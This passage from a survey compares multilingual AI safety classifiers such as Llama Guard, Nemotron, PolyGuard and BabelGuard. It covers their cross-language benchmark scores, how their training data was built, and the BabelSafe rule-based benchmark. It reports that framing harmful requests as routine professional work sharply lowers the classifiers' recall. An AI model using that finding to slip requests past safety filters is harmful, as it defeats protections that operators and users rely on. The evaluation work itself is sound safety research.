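Joshi and colleagues also publish recall for MultiJail in English, Arabic, Thai and Chinese, but they seem to have labelled the English prompts differently. Their English recall and F1 are consistent only if 34 of the 315 prompts count as safe, whereas every prompt counts as harmful in the other three languages. Their XSafety results have the same problem, so the gap between English and the other languages there is meaningless.

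The share of MultiJail's 315 prompts that each model flagged in English can be calculated from the published scores and compared with the model's recall in the other languages.

| Model | Share flagged, English | Share flagged, Arabic, Thai and Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 64% | 63% | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59% | 57% | 2 |
| Nemotron V2 | 86% | 48% | 38 |
| Nemotron v3 | 90% | 91% | −1 |
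| PolyGuard 7B | 91% | 87% | 4 |

On this test, Llama Guard 4 therefore misses more harmful requests than Llama Guard 3. The increase is about the same in English as in the other languages, so the language gap is about as wide as before.

### Nemotron Safety Guard

Version 1 of NVIDIA's model is called Aegis-Defensive in other studies. Version 2 is also called Aegis-2.0 or NemoGuard, and version 3 is often called CultureGuard, after the method that produced its training data.

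No single test covers the first two versions, but they can be roughly compared on PolyGuardPrompts because Kumar and colleagues and the AAIG team report similar scores there for other models. Version 1 averages 66.5 in Kumar and colleagues' test and version 2 averages 57.5 in the AAIG team's, so the second version was probably worse outside English than the first.

#### How NVIDIA made version 3 multilingual

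Versions 2 and 3 both use Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as their base model. Joshi and colleagues adapted version 2's English training data in four steps:

1. A language model separated examples tied to a particular culture from general ones. A request for help robbing a house is general, while a joke about an ethnic group is cultural.
2. Another language model rewrote the cultural examples for each target culture, changing names, food, festivals and other details. Four models then voted on whether each new text was harmful, and the team kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label.
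3. Google Translate translated the examples into eight languages.
4. Two filters removed examples whose label changed after translation back into English, or whose translation a language model rated as poor.

The researchers also added jailbreak prompts and replies, bringing the total to 386,661 examples in nine languages, including the test data. The cultural rewriting was uneven. GPT-4o rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the language model used for the rewriting sometimes returned the text unchanged.

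The next table gives F1 for both versions in NVIDIA's test.

| Test set | V2: English | Eight others | Gap | v3: English | Eight others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's prompts | 86.3 | 61.1 | 25.1 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 1.5 |
| NVIDIA's replies | 87.3 | 77.9 | 9.4 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 1.0 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | 82.7 | 54.5 | 28.2 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 5.2 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, replies | 75.8 | 67.6 | 8.2 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 1.6 |
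| RTP-LX, prompts | 97.3 | 62.6 | 34.7 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 5.3 |

English scores barely change, so almost all of the narrowing comes from better results in the other languages. The largest gain is on Arabic prompts in RTP-LX, where F1 rises from 24.5 to 88.9.

#### Translation made most of the difference

Joshi and colleagues also trained versions with only some of these additions. Averaged over eight multilingual tests, version 2 scores 64.2, and a model trained on filtered translations without cultural rewriting scores 81.7. Adding cultural rewriting raises the average to 82.8, the jailbreak examples then raise it to 83.1, and further quality filtering raises it to 84.2. The filtered translations account for 17.5 of the 20 points gained.

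This is stronger evidence that multilingual training helps than the comparison between WildGuard and PolyGuard, because those two have different base models. The averages include XSafety and MultiJail, whose English labels are inconsistent, but the improvement is just as clear on the other tests.

Training on a few languages gave most of the benefit. The researchers trained models on two to twelve languages and tested each in 17. On NVIDIA's prompts, the average F1 was 79.1 after training on English and Hindi, 84.3 after adding Arabic and Japanese, and only 85.3 with twelve languages. Many of the test languages, such as Czech, Danish and Finnish, were in none of the models' training data. But the tests included no low-resource languages such as Bengali or Swahili.

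#### Where the gap remains

The 1.5-point gap on NVIDIA's own prompts probably understates the real one. On the culturally rewritten part of the test, version 3 scores 89.7 in English but averages 95.8 in the other languages, and PolyGuard shows a similar difference. After the rewriting, a vote on labels removed doubtful examples, which likely made the non-English test easier than the English original. PolyGuard and Nemotron V2 were also among the four models that voted. The 5-point gaps on PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX prompts are better estimates.

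The gap is also larger in languages less similar to those in the training data, reaching 7 points in the *IndicGuard* test and 20 points in Abdullahi and colleagues' test of African languages.

### Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma

Joshi and colleagues also report results for two versions of IBM's Granite Guardian. In the table, version 3.3 runs without its optional reasoning mode, and each cell gives the F1 score in English, then the average F1 for the same eight languages.

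| Test set | Granite Guardian 3.1 | Gap | Granite Guardian 3.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's prompts | 83.7 / 78.0 | 5.7 | 85.2 / 74.2 | 11.0 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | 84.2 / 76.0 | 8.2 | 84.4 / 70.8 | 13.6 |
| RTP-LX, prompts | 91.9 / 85.6 | 6.3 | 94.4 / 76.2 | 18.1 |

English scores improve slightly from one version to the next on all three sets, so an operator who tested only in English would miss the losses, which are concentrated in a few languages. On RTP-LX, F1 falls from 86 to 60 in Hindi and from 71 to 48 in Thai, while French hardly changes. Turning on the reasoning mode narrows the gap between English and the other languages on all three sets, but on PolyGuardPrompts it does so only because the English score falls more than the others.

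ShieldGemma cannot be compared across generations, because its successor classifies only images. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons of text guard models still use the 2024 versions of ShieldGemma.

### From WildGuard to the models of 2026

*YuFeng-XGuard*, from the AAIG team, covers the widest range of recent models in a single test. The table gives F1 for prompts. "Others" means the 16 other languages in PolyGuardPrompts, but for RTP-LX it means only the languages that the team doesn't list separately. Nemotron Reasoning is a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before the label.

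| Model | Year | PolyGuardPrompts: English | Others | Gap | RTP-LX: English | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 88.8 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 88.8 | 43.3 | 45.5 |
| Nemotron V2 8B | 2025 | 82.6 | 54.9 | 27.7 | 87.8 | 41.1 | 46.7 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 2025 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 3.3 | 87.5 | 76.6 | 10.9 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 2025 | 84.1 | 79.9 | 4.2 | 88.4 | 78.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 2025 | 89.8 | 86.4 | 3.4 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 2.5 |
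| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 2025 | 86.7 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 32.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 2025 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 4.5 | 85.6 | 71.4 | 14.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 2026 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 2.6 | 87.7 | 79.8 | 7.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 2026 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 4.1 | 87.7 | 73.5 | 14.2 |

The largest improvement is from WildGuard to PolyGuard, which was trained on translations of WildGuard's data. The two models score almost the same in English, but PolyGuard scores 12 points higher in the other languages of PolyGuardPrompts and 33 points higher in the "others" group of RTP-LX. PolyGuard's training data is similar to PolyGuardPrompts, which may explain some of the 12-point gain but not the gain on RTP-LX.

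Later models improved much less on PolyGuardPrompts. The smallest gaps are within the range of translation errors, so this test can no longer clearly show whether newer models are better in languages other than English.

They still differ on RTP-LX, but Qwen3Guard's gap is 2.5 points in strict mode and 32 in loose mode. The difference between these two modes of the same model is almost as large as the improvement from WildGuard to PolyGuard.

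Small models have improved too. YuFeng-XGuard's 0.6-billion-parameter version was trained on the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter one, and it scores within a point of PolyGuard 7B in the other languages of PolyGuardPrompts. On RTP-LX, its gap is still 6 points wider than the larger version's.

A recently released model can still have a large gap. In Mistral AI's own test, Shieldstral, released in August 2026, scores about 23 points lower on prompts in the "others" group than on English prompts.

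### BabelSafe and prompts based on local rules

Most of these tests use translated English prompts and a general list of harms. For BabelSafe, first released in May 2026 and later revised, Zhao and colleagues instead collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI. They then had language models write test prompts about the rules in these documents directly in each local language.

The benchmark has 13 language settings: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish settings use only the EU AI Act, and the French one combines it with national documents. GPT-5 extracted the rules from each document in its original language. The number of rules ranges from 10 in Turkish to 157 in Chinese.

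The prompts have two main levels of difficulty, apart from a set of adversarial attacks:

- **Seed prompts** ask for something that breaks a rule. Each has a safe counterpart with a similar wording but a permitted purpose.
- **Refined prompts** present the same kind of request as ordinary professional or bureaucratic work, with local institutions and customs. The safe ones mention the forbidden practice but ask for something lawful.

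Five language models labelled each text after reading the relevant rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept the text only if at least four chose the same label. Human annotators who also saw the rule agreed with the labels 88% of the time on seed prompts and 83% on refined ones.

#### The results

The table compares each model's published average on the six older test sets with its results on the new prompts. The average appears to mix F1 and recall. The other columns give recall and then the false positive rate, both in percent.

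| Model | Average score, older sets | Seed prompts | Refined prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 58 | 35 / 19 | 21 / 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60 | 34 / 3 | 3 / 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55 | 30 / 4 | 16 / 1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 77 | 67 / 22 | 21 / 2 |
| Nemotron v3 | 76 | 59 / 16 | 14 / 0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 69 | 44 / 6 | 4 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 71 | 94 / 27 | 72 / 0 |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 79 | 83 / 13 | 57 / 5 |
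| BabelGuard 7B | 82 | 99 / 6 | 97 / 19 |

Apart from the researchers' own models, PolyGuard has the highest average on the older sets, but it catches only 21% of the harmful refined prompts. DuoGuard also catches 21%, though its average is 19 points lower. Llama Guard 4 catches only 16%, which is more than Llama Guard 3 does.

BabelGuard, the researchers' own guard model, builds on a diffusion language model, which can generate several parts of its answer at once. The larger version can take a written rule with each text and explain which rule the text breaks. Its training data includes 31,000 BabelSafe examples that follow the same rules and templates as the new test prompts, so high scores on those prompts are to be expected.

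BabelGuard also trained on 25,000 examples from PolyGuard's training data and 25,000 from Nemotron v3's, which gives it an advantage on two of the older sets. Without them, the larger version's average falls from 82 to 79, still above PolyGuard's 77. But PolyGuard's average includes its unusually low score for replies. If PolyGuard scored 74 there, as it does in other tests, its average would also be about 79.

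#### Language or policy?

PolyGuard's average recall of 21% doesn't show whether it handles other languages worse than English, because Zhao and colleagues publish scores by language only for BabelGuard 7B. If each setting has the same number of prompts, PolyGuard might catch 21% of harmful prompts in every language, including English, which would mean that it recognises these violations poorly regardless of language. It would have the same average if it caught every harmful prompt in English and about 14% elsewhere, which would be a very large language gap.

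Other evidence points to policy and prompt style. PolyGuard officially supports every language in BabelSafe except Turkish, and its scores on PolyGuardPrompts are only slightly lower in most of these languages than in English. Its recall also falls from 67% on seed prompts to 21% on refined ones, which cover the same languages and rules, so disguising a request as office work must matter a great deal.

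Guard models also don't normally check for violations of many of the rules, such as those requiring human oversight, record-keeping and labels on AI-generated content. A request to deploy a system without the required oversight may break the EU AI Act, but it doesn't resemble the violent crimes or hate speech in Llama Guard's categories. An operator who wants to block only the usual harms might not consider missing such a prompt an error.

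Only gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard 7B received the relevant rule with each prompt. This may explain much of gpt-oss-safeguard's lead over the other existing models, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it without the rules. They did test an early version of BabelGuard both ways, after leaving a tenth of the rules out of its training. On refined prompts about those rules, with the language unchanged, giving it the rule raised its recall from 56% to 72%.

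BabelGuard's scores vary little by language. On refined prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 92 in English and between 88 and 93 in the other settings. These scores show that one model can learn the task in all of them, but not that PolyGuard or Llama Guard interprets the prompts equally well.

Scores by language for the other models would help, but they wouldn't fully separate the effects of language and policy, because each setting has its own rules and prompts. A low score in Chinese could come from the language or from the 157 Chinese rules. A clearer test would be to translate the Chinese prompts into English and run the same guard model on both versions, with and without the rule.
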